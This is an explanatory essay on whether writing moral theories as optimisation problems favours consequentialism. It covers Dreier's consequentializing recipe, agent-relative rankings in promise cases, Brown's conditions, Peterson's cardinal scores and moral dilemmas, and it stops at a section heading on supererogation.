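# Whether formalising ethics as optimisation favours any moral theory

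## What does it mean to write a moral theory as an optimisation problem?

A moral theory is a general account of which acts are right or wrong, and usually of why. An optimisation problem consists of a set of options, a rule that scores each one, and an instruction to choose one with the highest score. Some moral theories are already close to that form. The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who gave utilitarianism its first classic statement in 1789, held that people ought to bring about the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Other theories look nothing like it, because principles such as "do not lie" and "act as a generous person would" contain no quantity to maximise.

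Philosophers have nonetheless rewritten many of these other theories as instructions to maximise something, and they disagree about what follows. Some think that the maximising form captures what made utilitarianism attractive. Others think that the rewriting proves very little, because one can also translate theories in the opposite direction. The dispute depends on a few ordinary words that its participants use in slightly technical ways.

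### The parts of the problem

An option is one of the acts open to a person in a given choice, and the menu is the full set of options. Each option has an outcome, which in this debate means everything that would be the case if the person took the option, including the act itself. Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, treats an outcome as a whole possible world, a complete way things might be, so that choosing between acts amounts to choosing between worlds. Because the outcome includes the act, a score can reflect the breaking of a promise as well as the disappointment it causes. If an outcome were only what comes after an act, as in everyday speech, the score could reflect only the disappointment.

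The rule that assigns the scores is the objective function. Card and Smith (2020), in *On Consequentialism and Fairness*, write the whole instruction on one line:

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a \in A} v(c_a)$$

Here $A$ is the menu, $c_a$ stands for all the consequences of act $a$, and $v$ is the objective function. "Arg max" means the option with the highest score, not the score itself. If two options tie for the highest score, either will do.

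In mathematics, a constraint is a condition that rules out options before the rest are scored and compared. Moral philosophers use the word more narrowly. *Deontological ethics* (McNaughton and Rawling, 2011) uses it for moral restrictions that may require a person not to maximise the good, and that do not stem from her special relationships to others. Both meanings apply when Card and Smith describe deontological theories as constraints on $A$, where the agent first removes the forbidden acts and then chooses among the rest.

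### Three families of theory

Consequentialism is the view that an act is right because no available alternative has a higher-ranked outcome. Utilitarianism is its best-known version, and in its usual modern form it ranks outcomes by the total welfare of everyone affected. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* entry divides classic utilitarianism into eleven claims, most pairs of which are logically independent. One is that an act is right only if no available alternative has better consequences. Two others are that the value of the whole depends on the values of its parts, and that a benefit to one person matters as much as a similar benefit to anyone else. Someone can accept the first claim and reject the other two, so a maximiser need not be a utilitarian.

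Deontology is the family of theories on which some acts are required or forbidden however good or bad their outcomes. For example, a surgeon may not kill one healthy patient to save five others with his organs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) explains that deontologists typically want each person to obey the moral norms, rather than wanting as much obedience in the world as possible. They would forbid a killing even if it would prevent several killings by other people. They usually also permit a person to sometimes do less good than she could.

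Virtue ethics explains right action through good character. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Virtue Ethics* (2003) contrasts it with utilitarianism and deontology using a case where all three agree that someone in need should obviously be helped. The utilitarian points to the welfare that helping would produce, the deontologist to a rule such as "do unto others as you would be done by", and the virtue ethicist to the fact that helping would be charitable or benevolent. Virtue ethicists disagree about how character makes an act right. Michael Slote looks to the motives the person actually has, while Linda Zagzebski looks to what someone with practical wisdom would characteristically do. Neither account obviously provides something to maximise. People have virtues to different degrees, but how honest a person is does not by itself give a score for an act.

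### A small case

Suppose Mara must choose among three options, A, B and C, which affect the welfare of two people. She has promised to choose C. The welfare figures include any distress that breaking the promise would cause.

| Option | First person's welfare | Second person's welfare | Sum | Welfare of the worse-off | Promise kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 12 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 6 | 5 | 11 | 5 | 0 |
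| C | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 1 |

A utilitarian maximises the sum and ranks the options A, B, C from best to worst. Someone who cares only about how the worse-off person fares maximises the next column and ranks them B, C, A. Scoring 1 for keeping the promise and 0 for breaking it puts C first, with A and B tied. All three rankings come from maximising something, so we can't predict what Mara will do if we know only that she is a maximiser.

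The promise could also be written as a constraint. This rules out A and B, which break the promise, so C wins under any objective function because it is the only option left. In this choice, the constraint and the promise score select the same option. It is much harder to say whether they would still agree if two promises conflicted, or if Mara could break hers to stop other people breaking theirs.

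It is less clear from the table what a virtue ethicist would choose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an honest person treats "that would be a lie" as a strong, though perhaps not overriding, reason against making a statement. If a faithful person treats a promise in the same way, C is probably right, but that depends on what was promised, to whom, and how badly off the second person is at a welfare of 2. One could add a column headed "closeness to what a wise and decent person would do", but somebody would first have to work out what such a person would do.

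### Rankings, sums and risk

The columns rest on rather different assumptions. To choose a best option Mara needs only a ranking, and a ranking needs no numbers. Dietrich and List (2017), in *What Matters and How it Matters*, write the permissible options in a situation $K$ as

$$R(K) = \{x \in [K] : x \succeq y \text{ for all } y \in [K]\}$$

where $[K]$ is the menu and $x \succeq y$ means that $x$ ranks at least as high as $y$. In words, an option is permissible if it beats or ties with everything on the menu. Brown asks two main things of the ranking. It must be transitive, meaning that if $x$ is at least as good as $y$ and $y$ at least as good as $z$, then $x$ is at least as good as $z$. It must also be complete, so that of any two outcomes one is at least as good as the other. The 1 and 0 in the promise column do no more than record such a ranking, and 700 and 3 would have served as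 well.

Adding welfare requires more information than comparing levels of it. If we replace every welfare figure in the table by its square root, each person's outcomes stay in the same order, and so do comparisons of who is better off than whom. But the sum for A is now about 4.58 and the sum for B about 4.69, so B overtakes A. The utilitarian's choice of A therefore depended on the 4 units the first person gains in moving from B to A really being more than the 3 units the second person loses. That comparison requires a meaningful unit of welfare that is the same for both people. Whether welfare has such a unit is a question about measurement. The rule about the worse-off still chooses B, because it compares levels of welfare and never adds them.

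Some philosophers reject addition for a different reason. Brown declines to build into consequentialism the assumption, called atomism, that the goodness of a whole equals the sum of the goodness of its parts. Two things might each be better than a third on their own but worse than it together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on consequentialism gives a more concrete example, in which a world that contains a crime and its punishment may be better than one where the crime goes unpunished, even though the punishment adds pain. Someone who thinks so can still maximise by ranking whole worlds without adding up the goodness of their parts.

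Then there is risk. Mara will rarely know for certain what her options lead to. The orthodox advice, which Steele and Stefánsson, in *Decision Theory*, summarise, is to prefer the option with the greatest expected desirability. In the notation above, one takes each possible consequence $c$ of act $a$, multiplies its score by its probability, and adds up the results:

$$\sum_c p(c \mid a)\, v(c)$$

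Suppose a fourth option gives an even chance of A's outcome or C's. Its expected total welfare is ½ × 12 + ½ × 8 = 10, which is less than B's 11, so B ranks higher. If B's outcome scored 9 instead of 11, the three outcomes would stay in the same order, but the fourth option would rank above B. Expected value, like addition across people, therefore depends on the distances between scores, which a ranking alone does not provide.

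Not everyone agrees that rightness should depend on expected consequences. The same Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes Alice, who buys a runaway teenager a bus ticket home, after which the bus crashes in a freak accident and the teenager dies. Alice acted wrongly, though blamelessly, if actual consequences determine rightness, but she acted rightly if expected consequences do. Card and Smith also spread the score over time. They add up the value of the world at each future moment, multiplying later moments by a discount factor between 0 and 1. At 0 only the immediate consequences count, and at 1 the distant future counts as much as tomorrow. They note that a consequentialist need not divide up the future in this way.

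### What an objective function is for

People may have different purposes in writing a score for a moral theory, and a score can serve one purpose well but fail at another.

The least ambitious job is to reproduce the theory's verdicts, meaning its judgements that acts are permissible, required or wrong. To consequentialize a non-consequentialist theory is to do this by building a ranking of outcomes whose maximisation gives the same verdicts. The result is a counterpart theory. Brown defines consequentialism itself in terms of verdicts. In his usage, a consequentialist claims that an act is right exactly when it maximises the good, but does not claim that it is right because it does so.

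Explaining the verdicts is harder, because the score has to pick out the right-maker, the feature that ultimately makes an act right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* entry gives the example of a believer who holds that lying is wrong because God wills people to keep the Ten Commandments. A consequentialist can copy her verdicts by ranking outcomes in which the agent breaks no commandment above outcomes in which the agent breaks one. He then agrees that lying is wrong, but he thinks it is wrong because the outcome ranks low. Similarly, a deontologist can accept that the promise column in Mara's table correctly records what she should do, and still insist that C is right because she gave her word, not because of the figure 1.

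Mara might also consult the score when she decides what to do. Utilitarians have mostly not asked for this. Bentham did not expect anyone to run his calculus before every moral judgement, and Henry Sidgwick, the most systematic of the classic utilitarians, wrote that the end which supplies the standard of rightness need not be the end people consciously aim at. Philosophers distinguish a criterion of rightness, which determines whether an act is right, from a decision procedure, which people use to choose. Aiming directly at something can even be a poor way to get it, as in Brown's example of falling asleep. So a utilitarian might well advise Mara to keep her promises out of habit, on the grounds that people who calculate case by case make too many mistakes.

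The philosopher Seth Lazar consequentialises his own deontological theory, writing it as a score to be maximised, so that he can apply the tools of decision theory to cases where people have imperfect information. He describes his interest as purely instrumental. The score is useful for working out what to do under risk, and he does not need it to explain why anything is right.

### Four ways a formalism could favour a theory

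The word "favour" hides a similar variety, and an answer in one sense can leave the others wide open.

Formalising ethics as optimisation might favour a moral theory in the sense that the formalism can express only that theory, or only that family of theories. Evidence for this would be a set of moral verdicts that no objective function reproduces. The table contains three scores with three different winners, which is some evidence that the formalism can express different theories, but a single choice is an easy test. Any difficulty would come from requiring one ranking to give the right verdicts across many menus and many people, and Brown argues that for some theories no ranking can.

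Another possibility is that the formalism makes the favoured theory the true explanation of right and wrong. This claim is far stronger than the first, and evidence about verdicts alone does not obviously bear on it. "Earnest" consequentializers, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on consequentializing calls them, think that something about act-consequentialism is uniquely compelling, and that this is a reason to want the ranking to explain why acts are right or wrong. A Kantian could try the reverse by saying that respect for humanity is what ultimately makes an act right, and then assuming that an act shows respect exactly when it maximises happiness. She would reach every utilitarian verdict but give a Kantian explanation for it.

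The bias could also lie in what people add to the bare form. People who set out to maximise seldom stop at a ranking. They add real numbers, then a common unit of welfare, a sum over people, expected value and perhaps a discount factor. Any of these additions might exclude a theory that the ranking alone allowed. In Mara's case, B and C are excluded by the requirement that the score be the two people's total welfare, not by maximisation itself.

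Lastly, a formalism may simply make one theory easier to state or to compute. Card and Smith chose to write about consequentialism partly because it might seem, "at first glance", to have a natural affinity with optimisation. It is easy to see why. Their utilitarian objective function fits on a line:

$$v(s) = \sum_{e \in E} w_e(s)$$

For a utilitarian, the value of a state of the world $s$ is the sum of the well-being $w_e$ of every entity $e$ that counts. Virtue ethics has no formula this short, but Card and Smith concede that estimating everyone's well-being in even one hypothetical state of the world might be infeasible. By contrast, Mara only has to remember what she said to fill in the promise column.

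## Can any moral theory be turned into something to maximise?

A score that only has to reproduce a theory's verdicts is easy to make. If the theory sorts the options in every menu into permitted and wrong, we can score each permitted option 1 and each wrong option 0, then tell the agent to pick an option with the highest score.

### A score made from the verdicts

Write $P(A)$ for the set of options that the theory permits in the menu $A$. The score of an option $x$ in that menu is

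$$v_A(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x \in P(A) \\ 0 & \text{if } x \notin P(A) \end{cases}$$

Suppose the theory permits at least one option in $A$. Then the highest score in the menu is 1, and an option scores 1 exactly when the theory permits it. So the top-scoring options are exactly the permitted ones:

$$\arg\max_{x \in A} v_A(x) = P(A)$$

The proof doesn't depend on what the theory is about. It works for the Ten Commandments, and it would work for a theory that required people to always choose the option that comes first alphabetically.

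The proof does need at least one permitted option in every menu. In a moral dilemma, where every option is wrong, all options score 0, so they tie for first place and a maximiser may choose any of them. The proof also relies on giving the same option different scores in different menus, which is why $v$ has the subscript $A$. Suppose a theory requires people to give at least half of what they could. A gift of £50 scores 1 for someone who could give at most £100, but it scores 0 if she could also give £200. If the theory permits one person to do something but forbids another to do it, the score must also vary between people.

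We need to know all of the theory's verdicts before we can write down any scores, so the scores can't help with a hard case. A commenter in the online discussion *(Almost) every moral theory can be represented by a utility function* describes much the same function and calls the result "as true as it is irrelevant". That seems a little harsh, because the construction does show that the instruction to maximise something excludes almost no theory by itself. If writing ethics as optimisation excludes a theory that has no dilemmas, it must be because of some further restriction on the score.

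Many theories also make finer distinctions than the one between permitted and wrong. Peterson (2008), in *The Asymmetry Argument*, imagines Brutus deciding what to do about Caesar. Murdering Caesar and doing nothing are both forbidden and get 0. Forcing him to resign and putting him in prison are permissible and get 1. Kindly asking him to resign gets 2 because it is supererogatory, meaning that it goes beyond duty. These numbers record the verdicts, but if Brutus had to maximise them, he would have to ask kindly, which the theory doesn't require. Maximising gives the right permissions only if all the permissible options tie for the highest score. A second ranking can then record which of them go beyond duty. A University of Bristol thesis, *An investigation into the formal representation*, represents supererogation in this way, with a relation that covers only the permissible options.

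### The philosophers' recipe

Consequentializers usually want to do more than assign numbers to a theory's verdicts. They rank outcomes, and they normally expect an outcome to keep its place in the ranking whatever other options are available. The American philosopher James Dreier gave the standard method in 1993. Baumann, in *Going Algorithmic*, and Brown both report that Dreier proposed counting the features of an act that are relevant under a theory as part of the act's consequences.

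Take a theory on which people must keep their promises and should otherwise produce as much welfare as they can. The recipe goes like this:

1. List the features that the theory treats as relevant. Here they are whether the agent breaks a promise, and how much welfare there is in total.
2. Describe each outcome fully enough to include those features. If Mara takes option A from the earlier table, the outcome contains 12 units of welfare and also the fact that she broke her word.
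3. Rank the outcomes so that, in every menu, the top-ranked ones belong to exactly the options that the theory permits.

Most of the difficulty is in the last step. One can do it mechanically, by working out the theory's verdict on every possible pair of options. Brown uses this method in a proof, ranking $y$ at least as high as $x$ just when $y$ is permitted in a choice between those two alone. If Mara had only A and B, she would break her promise either way, so the theory would require A, which produces more welfare. It would require C in a choice between C and either of the others. The ranking is therefore C, A, B. The theory also requires C when all three options are available, so the ranking agrees with it there.

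This method may not always work. The verdicts on pairs might form a cycle, or the verdict on a menu of three might conflict with the verdicts on pairs. The method would then produce no usable ranking, though the 1 and 0 scores might still work.

Dreier left the weights open. For an absolute ban on breaking promises, he suggested giving a broken promise a "lexically prior" negative weight, so that we compare outcomes by their broken promises before anything else. S. A. Schroeder, in *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, describes a similar treatment of an absolute ban on lying, in which each agent assigns infinite disvalue to her own lies. Douglas Portmore generalised this approach in *Consequentializing moral theories* (2007). He proposed that a consequentialist can treat anything a theory considers relevant to whether an act is right as relevant to the ranking of outcomes.

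This approach can include even unlikely theories such as virtue ethics. Peterson describes an act as a pair of states of affairs, the one before it and the one it brings about. He suggests that for a virtue ethicist, an act is right if it brings about the same state a fully virtuous agent would have brought about and is triggered by similar mental states. A consequentializer can then rank acts by how closely they match this ideal, though it takes longer to describe than a sum of happiness.

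Portmore's deontic equivalence thesis holds that every remotely plausible non-consequentialist theory has a consequentialist counterpart with the same verdicts. Each theory can have its own counterpart, so no single version of consequentialism has to match them all. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the verdicts should match, or nearly match, in every possible world, so philosophers' invented cases count as much as real ones.

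Baumann explains that consequentializers mostly use the phrase "remotely plausible" to set aside theories with awkward structural features, such as moral dilemmas. If they set aside too many theories this way, the thesis stops being interesting.

### What counts as a consequence?

The second step of the recipe needs the broad notion of an outcome, which includes the act itself. Utilitarians had little use for this notion because they cared about pleasure and pain, and all the pleasure and pain that an act produces comes after the act.

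Philosophers began to move away from an exclusive concern with pleasure before anyone broadened the notion of an outcome. John Stuart Mill argued in 1861 that some pleasures are better in kind than others, and in 1903 G. E. Moore denied that pleasure is the only thing good in itself. Once other things could count, the act itself could be one of them. A. C. Ewing wrote in 1948 that breaking a promise is intrinsically bad. If so, a broken promise makes an outcome worse, even if nobody is less happy.

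Andrew Oldenquist took a more radical line in 1966, arguing that we can't separate acts from their consequences in any way that matters morally, because to say what somebody did is already to say what happened. On his account, lying is a consequence of speaking in a certain way, and speaking is a consequence of intentions and bodily movements. John Atwell objected three years later, and Baumann illustrates the objection with a student who writes answers on cards and looks at them during an exam. Those events make up the cheating rather than causing it as a further event. Baumann also thinks that Oldenquist comes close to redefining "consequence", in which case his claim would no longer be about consequences in the usual sense.

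Dreier avoids the strange causal story by treating my having told a lie as a constitutive consequence of my lying rather than a causal one. In his example, a woman's practice of her badminton serve has effects such as better fitness, but she may also value the practice itself as part of what makes her life good. John Broome similarly argued in 1991 that whenever someone does something, one consequence is that she has done it. On this account, the badness of breaking a promise can also count as a bad feature of the outcome.

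A consequentialist can also take the past into account. Peterson quotes Derek Parfit's point that a consequentialist can think it better for benefits to go to people who were worse off earlier, or bad for people to be punished for crimes they did not commit. The ranking of two distributions of happiness can then depend on what happened years before.

### One promise against two

Even with all of this in the outcome, the recipe can give the wrong verdict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a case in which Abe can prevent Bert and Carl from each breaking a promise, but only by breaking a promise of his own. Suppose the three promises matter equally and nothing else is at stake. Many people think Abe should keep his promise. Yet if broken promises are bad, two must be worse than one, so the recipe requires Abe to break his.

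The natural first attempt is to deduct one point for every broken promise, but this favours Abe breaking his. Deducting three points for Abe's promise and one for each of the others gives the right answer for Abe. But if Bert can save Abe's promise on another occasion by breaking his own, the extra weight on Abe's promise counts in favour of Bert breaking his.

| Points deducted | Who chooses | Total if he breaks his promise | Total if he keeps it | Higher score |
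|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for any promise | Abe, with two others at stake | −1 | −2 | Break |
| 3 for Abe's, 1 for others | Abe, with two others at stake | −3 | −2 | Keep |
| 3 for Abe's, 1 for others | Bert, with Abe's at stake | −1 | −3 | Break |
| 3 for the chooser's own, 1 for others | Abe, with two others at stake | −3 | −2 | Keep |
| 3 for the chooser's own, 1 for others | Bert, with Abe's at stake | −3 | −1 | Keep |

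Choosing other positive weights $w_A$, $w_B$ and $w_C$ for Abe, Bert and Carl doesn't help. Abe keeps his promise only if $w_A > w_B + w_C$, and Bert keeps his only if $w_B > w_A$. Together these imply $w_B > w_B + w_C$, which is impossible because $w_C$ is positive.

The problem arises even without adding. Suppose there are two possible outcomes, one in which only Abe breaks a promise and one in which only Bert does. If the choice is Abe's, he should choose the outcome in which Bert breaks his promise, but if it is Bert's, he should choose the one in which Abe does. No single ranking can put each outcome above the other.

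The last two rows of the table solve the problem by scoring outcomes differently for different people, which is called an agent-relative ranking. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen used this idea in the early 1980s, when he argued that a consequentialist can count the violation of a right as bad in itself and can also include agent-relative values. Broome later argued that maximising theories do not need a ranking that everyone shares, only a better-than relation that meets certain formal conditions.

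An outcome can be better relative to Abe without being better for him, since keeping his promise may cost him money and ruin his weekend. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the rankings differ because Abe is responsible for keeping his own promises in a way that he isn't for Bert's and Carl's. Relative rankings can also represent duties to friends and family. Peterson draws on Aristotle's idea that a virtuous person cares more about friends than strangers to suggest that someone might be right to save two friends rather than three strangers, while a person who knew none of them should save the three.

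Brown concludes that agent-relative theories give each person a different thing to maximise. In his analogy, two runners in a race both aim to win, but each wins only if she herself crosses the line before the other. Formally, we could rank pairs of a world and a person, so that the world in which Abe breaks his promise has one rank from Abe's position and another from Bert's. Brown does not think this rescues the idea of one good that everybody ought to maximise.

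We may be able to keep a shared ranking. The argument about two outcomes depends on Abe and Bert being able to face the same pair of worlds. Brown admits that this is unrealistic, and that his argument would lose its force if no two people could ever choose between the same worlds. A shared ranking could then take account of how each breach came about. It might deduct three points when someone breaks a promise to prevent other breaches, and one point otherwise. This gives the right verdicts for both Abe and Bert in the table. But it also implies that, even from a bystander's point of view, Abe's one broken promise would be worse than the other two, which many people will find hard to believe.

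In either version, a weight of three no longer favours keeping the promise once enough other promises are at stake. If there are four, Abe's total is −4 if he keeps his promise and −3 if he breaks it. Anyone who thinks Abe should keep his promise no matter how many other people's promises are at stake needs Dreier's lexical weight, or something like it.

### Promises now and promises later

Now suppose that only Abe's promises are at stake, and that breaking one today will prevent him from breaking two next week. An agent-relative ranking that deducts three points for each of his own breaches gives −3 if he breaks today's promise and −6 if he keeps it. Deontologists typically say that he still shouldn't break it. To match this verdict, the ranking must give today's promise more weight because it is the one he would be breaking now. For example, it could deduct three points for a promise he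 breaks today and one for each promise he breaks next week. Breaking today's promise would then score −3, and keeping it would score −2.

But next week Abe might face the same choice about the week after, and the participants in the forum discussion disagree about whether the heavier weight has to move with him. One says that an agent who refuses to lie needs a new ranking for almost every moment, because at each moment the infinite weight must fall on the lie he might tell then. Another replies that the earlier weights can stay where they are, because if the agent didn't lie yesterday, the penalty for lying yesterday makes no difference to what he should do today.

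On this reply, one fixed ranking might be enough if it counts each day's breaches as worse than all later ones put together. Such a ranking would give the right answer whenever Abe could break a promise today to keep later ones. But it seems to go wrong when he plans ahead. Suppose that on Sunday Abe can set only one reminder. If he sets it for Monday, he will forget two promises on Thursday. If he sets it for Thursday, he will forget one on Monday. Setting a reminder breaks no promise, so presumably he should set it for Thursday and break one promise instead of two. The fixed ranking favours setting it for Monday, because it counts one breach on Monday as worse than two on Thursday.

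A time-relative ranking can change between Sunday and Monday. Suppose Abe must either break one promise on Monday or break two on Thursday. On Sunday both days are in the future, so breaking one promise ranks above breaking two. On Monday the breach that day counts for more, so he keeps Monday's promise. So if the ranking depends only on which promises are broken and when, it has to be relative to time as well as to the agent.

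### Permission to do less

A ranking on which Abe must always do what is best, even relative to him, also leaves out the usual view that people may sometimes put themselves first but don't have to. Suppose you have two painkillers and need both to relieve your pain, while two strangers with the same pain need one each. Giving the tablets away would do twice as much good, but it seems that you may either keep them or give them away.

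Consequentializers have typically handled this with two rankings. One version, which Portmore calls Schefflerian utilitarianism, permits an act unless some alternative ranks higher both on the welfare of everyone except the agent and on total welfare with the agent's own share multiplied by ten.

| Option | Welfare of others | Total with your share × 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Take both tablets | 0 | 10 |
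| Give them to the strangers | 2 | 2 |

Neither option is higher on both rankings, so both are permissible. The multiplier of ten looks arbitrary, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks, and the second ranking is there only to get the right answers. Strictly speaking, a theory with two rankings is also no longer an instruction to maximise one thing.

### Peterson's numbers

All of these constructions could work with rankings alone, even where the tables use numbers for convenience. Peterson argues that rankings are not enough, because without meaningful distances between scores a consequentialist can't calculate expected value, add up the results of a series of decisions, or average the effects of following a rule. He therefore wants to show that every moral theory has a counterpart with a cardinal scale, on which the distances mean something. Graham Oddie and Peter Milne had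 already proved a theorem of this kind in 1991. Peterson objects that their theorem gives every outcome a real number, and that people would refuse to do this if they thought violating a right was infinitely worse than respecting it.

His own starting point is doubt about particular acts. Suppose that you are fairly sure you promised a librarian to return a book today. According to a theory on which people must keep their promises, the probability that you ought to return it might be 0.99. Write $p(x;A)$ for the probability that option $x$ has the highest moral status in the menu $A$, according to the theory. If $A$ is part of a larger menu $B$, write $p(A;B)$ for the probability that the top option in $B$ is one of those in $A$. Peterson assumes that these probabilities obey an axiom that the psychologist R. Duncan Luce had proposed in 1959 for ordinary choices:

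$$p(x;B) = p(x;A) \cdot p(A;B)$$

Peterson illustrates this with a diner choosing among two bottles of red wine and two of white. If she is indifferent between the colours, and between the two bottles of each colour, she will pick a given bottle with probability ½ × ½ = ¼. The probability is the same whether she chooses the colour first or chooses a bottle directly.

The rest of the proof is short. Let $u(x) = k \cdot p(x;B)$, where $k$ is any positive number. Since $p(A;B)$ is the sum of the probabilities of the options in $A$, and is assumed not to be zero, dividing by it gives

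$$p(x;A) = \frac{p(x;B)}{p(A;B)} = \frac{u(x)}{\sum_{y \in A} u(y)}$$

So we can recover the probabilities for every smaller menu from a score $u$. The ratios between scores are meaningful because only the constant $k$ is arbitrary. If your only options are to return the book or keep it, returning it scores 99 times as much as keeping it.

These scores reflect how likely an act is to be the right one, but not how much is at stake. If you were equally sure that you had promised to collect a small child from school, the ratio would again be 99 to 1, although breaking that promise would be far worse. For the same reason, a small lie and a murder could both score close to zero if each was almost certainly wrong. This is a serious limitation if the aim was to weigh how good or bad an act's possible results would be.

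The proof also assumes that exactly one option ranks first. If a theory ranked two options equal first with certainty, each would have a probability of 1, and the probabilities would sum to 2. Peterson could perhaps fix this by splitting the probability between tied options, but then adding a third equally good option would change each option's share, and he would have to check that Luce's axiom still held.

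Peterson says that nothing substantial about what anyone ought to do follows from the result. He values it for the questions it lets people ask, such as whether a duty ethicist should care about the duties people actually fulfil or the number they can expect to fulfil. He also uses it to argue that consequentialism has an advantage over its rivals. *A Royal Road to Consequentialism?* (2010) again defends the claim that all moral theories can be consequentialized.

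Applied work can use a simpler method. Lowry and Peterson (2012), in *Cost-benefit analysis and non-utilitarian ethics*, argue that cost-benefit analysis can respect moral rights, including absolute ones, by using what they call input filters and output filters. These filters resemble the constraint that ruled out two of Mara's options. The analyst can still add up costs and benefits as usual, without deciding how many units of welfare a right is worth.

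## Which moral verdicts resist being written as a maximum?

The simple recipe gave the wrong verdict on Abe's promise, and consequentializers responded by making the ranking more complicated. If they can do this without limit, they can copy any theory. Brown therefore begins by setting conditions that a ranking must meet. He tries to make them as generous to consequentializers as he can, and still finds three kinds of theory that no such ranking fits.

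### Brown's three conditions

In Brown's model, a choice consists of a person and a finite menu of possible worlds, and any person can face any menu. Write $P_i(A)$ for the options that a theory permits person $i$ to choose from menu $A$. The theory is consequentialist if there is exactly one complete ranking of worlds that puts the permitted options, and no others, at the top of every menu for every person. He proves that a theory passes this test exactly when it meets three conditions:

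- Agent neutrality: $P_i(A) = P_j(A)$. If two people face the same menu, the theory permits them the same options.
- No moral dilemmas: $P_i(A) \neq \varnothing$. The theory permits at least one option in every menu.
- Dominance: if $x$ and $y$ are both in $A$ and both in $B$, and $x \in P_i(A)$ but $y \notin P_i(A)$, then $y \notin P_i(B)$. If the theory permits $x$ and forbids $y$ in one menu, it must forbid $y$ in every menu that contains $x$.

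Any theory that comes from a single ranking meets all three. The top-ranked options on a menu are the same for everyone, and every finite menu has at least one. If $x$ is top-ranked on a menu and $y$ is on that menu but isn't top-ranked, then $x$ ranks above $y$ on every menu that contains both.

The other direction is harder, because we have to build the ranking from verdicts. Brown uses the verdicts on pairs, which might not be transitive. Suppose the theory permits $y$ beside $x$ and $z$ beside $y$, but permits only $x$ in a choice between $x$ and $z$. In a menu of all three, dominance makes $z$ wrong because $x is there. If $y$ were right in this menu, dominance would make $z$ wrong beside $y$, but the theory permits $z$ there, so $y$ must be wrong too. By the same reasoning, $x$ must be wrong, because otherwise $y$ would be wrong beside $x$. The theory then permits nothing from this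 menu, which contradicts the condition that there are no dilemmas.

The test requires exactly one ranking because Brown uses "the good" to name whatever people ought to maximise. "People ought to maximise the good" can still be false on this definition, although it sounds like a tautology. Eighteenth-century chemists used "phlogiston" to name the substance that burning bodies give off, and their theory failed because burning bodies give off no such substance. Similarly, a moral theory can conflict with consequentialism by implying that there is nothing people ought to maximise, or that there are several such things.

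Brown thinks these limits are good for consequentialism, because a view compatible with every possible set of verdicts would have no content. The limits also let opponents deny that there is any such thing as the good, instead of making the paradoxical-sounding claim that people should sometimes do less good than they could.

### A ranking for each person

Agent neutrality excludes theories that forbid violating a right even to prevent more violations by others. The usual reply is to use an agent-relative ranking, written as a single list of world-person pairs.

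Brown objects that if one such list fits a theory, many do. Abe chooses only between his own pairs, so no verdict depends on how one of his pairs compares with one of Bert's. We could move all of Bert's pairs up or down the list relative to Abe's without changing any verdict.

This argument seems to prove too much, because even utilitarianism, the clearest example of a maximising theory, would fail the revised test. A fairer test might require exactly one ranking per person, without comparing Abe's position with Bert's. Brown's proof suggests that this would work, because it builds the ranking from one person's verdicts and needs agent neutrality only to extend it to everyone else. A theory passes this test if it has no dilemmas and satisfies dominance, so agent-relative maximisation still excludes many theories.

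### When every option is wrong

Suikkanen's *Consequentializing Moral Dilemmas* describes David, who has forgetfully promised to call both his wife and a friend at exactly 5 p.m. He can call his wife, call his friend or call neither, and some theories imply that all three are wrong. If right acts score 1 and wrong acts score 0, the three options tie at 0, so a rule of maximising the score permits all of them, including calling neither. Changing the numbers doesn't help, because a finite list of numbers always has a highest member, so at least one option is always permitted.

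Cases like David's are hard to avoid for anyone who believes in absolute prohibitions. Brown's example is a theory that forbids every violation of a right and includes so many rights that people sometimes can't respect them all.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, James Dreier answers that a theory with such dilemmas isn't plausible, so consequentializers don't need to copy it. He thinks moral concepts are supposed to guide action, and a theory that forbids everything David could do gives him no guidance. Brown also finds dilemmas implausible, but he regards whether there are any as a substantive moral question, so a form of maximisation that rules them out isn't neutral on it.

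Peterson would allow a cyclic ranking, in which A outranks B, B outranks C, and C outranks A. If an act is wrong whenever an available alternative outranks it, then all three are wrong. This gives the right verdicts for David, but it requires an odd ranking. Each option in the cycle outranks one of the others, so calling neither person would have to outrank calling his wife or calling his friend, even though it breaks both promises and helps nobody.

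The circle also disappears if David has to call one of them. Unless two options can each outrank the other, at least one of the two calls is then permissible, even though his promises conflict as much as before. So cyclic rankings still rule out dilemmas with only two options. They also give up transitivity, which most people would expect of anything called "better than".

Douglas Portmore's proposal does handle cases with two options because, as Suikkanen explains, it lets the ranking depend on which act the person actually performs. If David calls his wife, calling his friend ranks higher, and if he calls his friend, calling his wife ranks higher. So whichever one he calls, he should have called the other. It is hard to see why the value of a phone call would change in this way, other than to give the desired verdict.

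On another approach, an act is permissible only if its outcome is good enough, and perhaps none of David's options reaches that minimum. Suikkanen objects with a case in which someone has tricked you into pressing a button. If you let go, Timothy will break his arm, and if you keep pressing, five billion people will die. Causing a broken arm presumably falls below the minimum in ordinary cases, so on this view both options are wrong. But surely you may let go of the button. Lowering the minimum doesn't solve the problem, because we can always find one option just below it and another far below it.

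Suikkanen thinks every repair he considers either creates dilemmas where common sense finds none or needs extra assumptions whose only support seems to be that they put the dilemmas in the right places.

In *Why Impossible Options Are Better*, Talbot (2020) argues that the other proposed approaches are inadequate and that we should include impossible acts among the options. In David's case, the simplest way is to add the option of making both calls at once. This option outranks everything he can actually do, so all his possible acts are wrong. The ranking can still put calling one person above calling neither. This fits Talbot's view that formal ethics should cover both degrees of wrongness and contrary-to-duty obligations, which concern what people should do if they are going to do wrong anyway.

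We would need a rule about which impossible acts to include. David also can't cure every disease by 5 p.m., and if that option counted, every choice would be a dilemma. But this repair still excludes quite a lot, at least in its simplest form, because in each menu the theory must permit either all the top-ranked real options or nothing. The theory can't permit a worse option while forbidding a better one, and it still satisfies dominance.

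### More than duty requires

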